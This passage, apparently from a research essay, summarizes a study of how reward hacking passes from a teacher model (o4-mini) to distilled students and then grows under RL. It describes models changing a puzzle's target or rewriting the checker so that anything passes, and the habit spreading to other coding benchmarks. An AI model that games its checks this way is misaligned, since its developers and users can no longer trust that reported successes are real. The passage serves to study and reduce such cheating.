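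*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a teacher that cheated without being asked to. In its task, a model receives one file with some numbers and a target, and another with a program that checks the answer. The model should write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and reaches the target, but it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the checker to accept anything. The researchers can always tell whether the model really solved the puzzle.

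The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept the 15,599 recordings that passed the checker, as a developer filtering by success would. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, contained cheating.

After SFT on these recordings, the students almost never cheated. But when the researchers then trained them using RL with the checker as the reward, several quickly learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. The same model had not learned to cheat when it went through RL without first being trained on the recordings. When the researchers removed the cheating recordings before SFT, cheating stayed near zero throughout RL, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without cheating.

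The student also copied the teacher's method. It rewrote the checker, as o4-mini sometimes had, while a smaller model that learned to cheat through RL alone changed the target. The habit spread to other programming problems. Among the Qwen2.5-7B solutions that passed the visible tests on a standard benchmark, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. Another student, Llama-3.1-8B, hardly cheated at all.

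These results support part of the safety argument, since imitation alone didn't make a rare habit common. But they also show that imitation gives little protection once RL follows it, much as Cohen and colleagues' theory predicts. Removing even rare cheats from the recordings is well worth the effort for a developer who plans to add RL.

The experiment comes close to comparing a student with its teacher on reward hacking, but Khalifa and colleagues didn't design it for that. They measured the teacher's hacking rate on its filtered recordings and the students' rates on other puzzles. They also had no version of o4-mini from before RL, so they can't show that outcome rewards taught it to cheat. And each puzzle takes a single turn, which gives a model far fewer ways to cheat than a long task does.

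Researchers could test this directly by saving a teacher before and after RL and training a separate student on recordings from each version, with all visible cheating removed. They would then give both teachers and both students long tasks that they could pass only by cheating. If the later version's student cheated more than the other student, it would have picked up a habit that RL gave its teacher, even though its training recordings contained no visible cheating.
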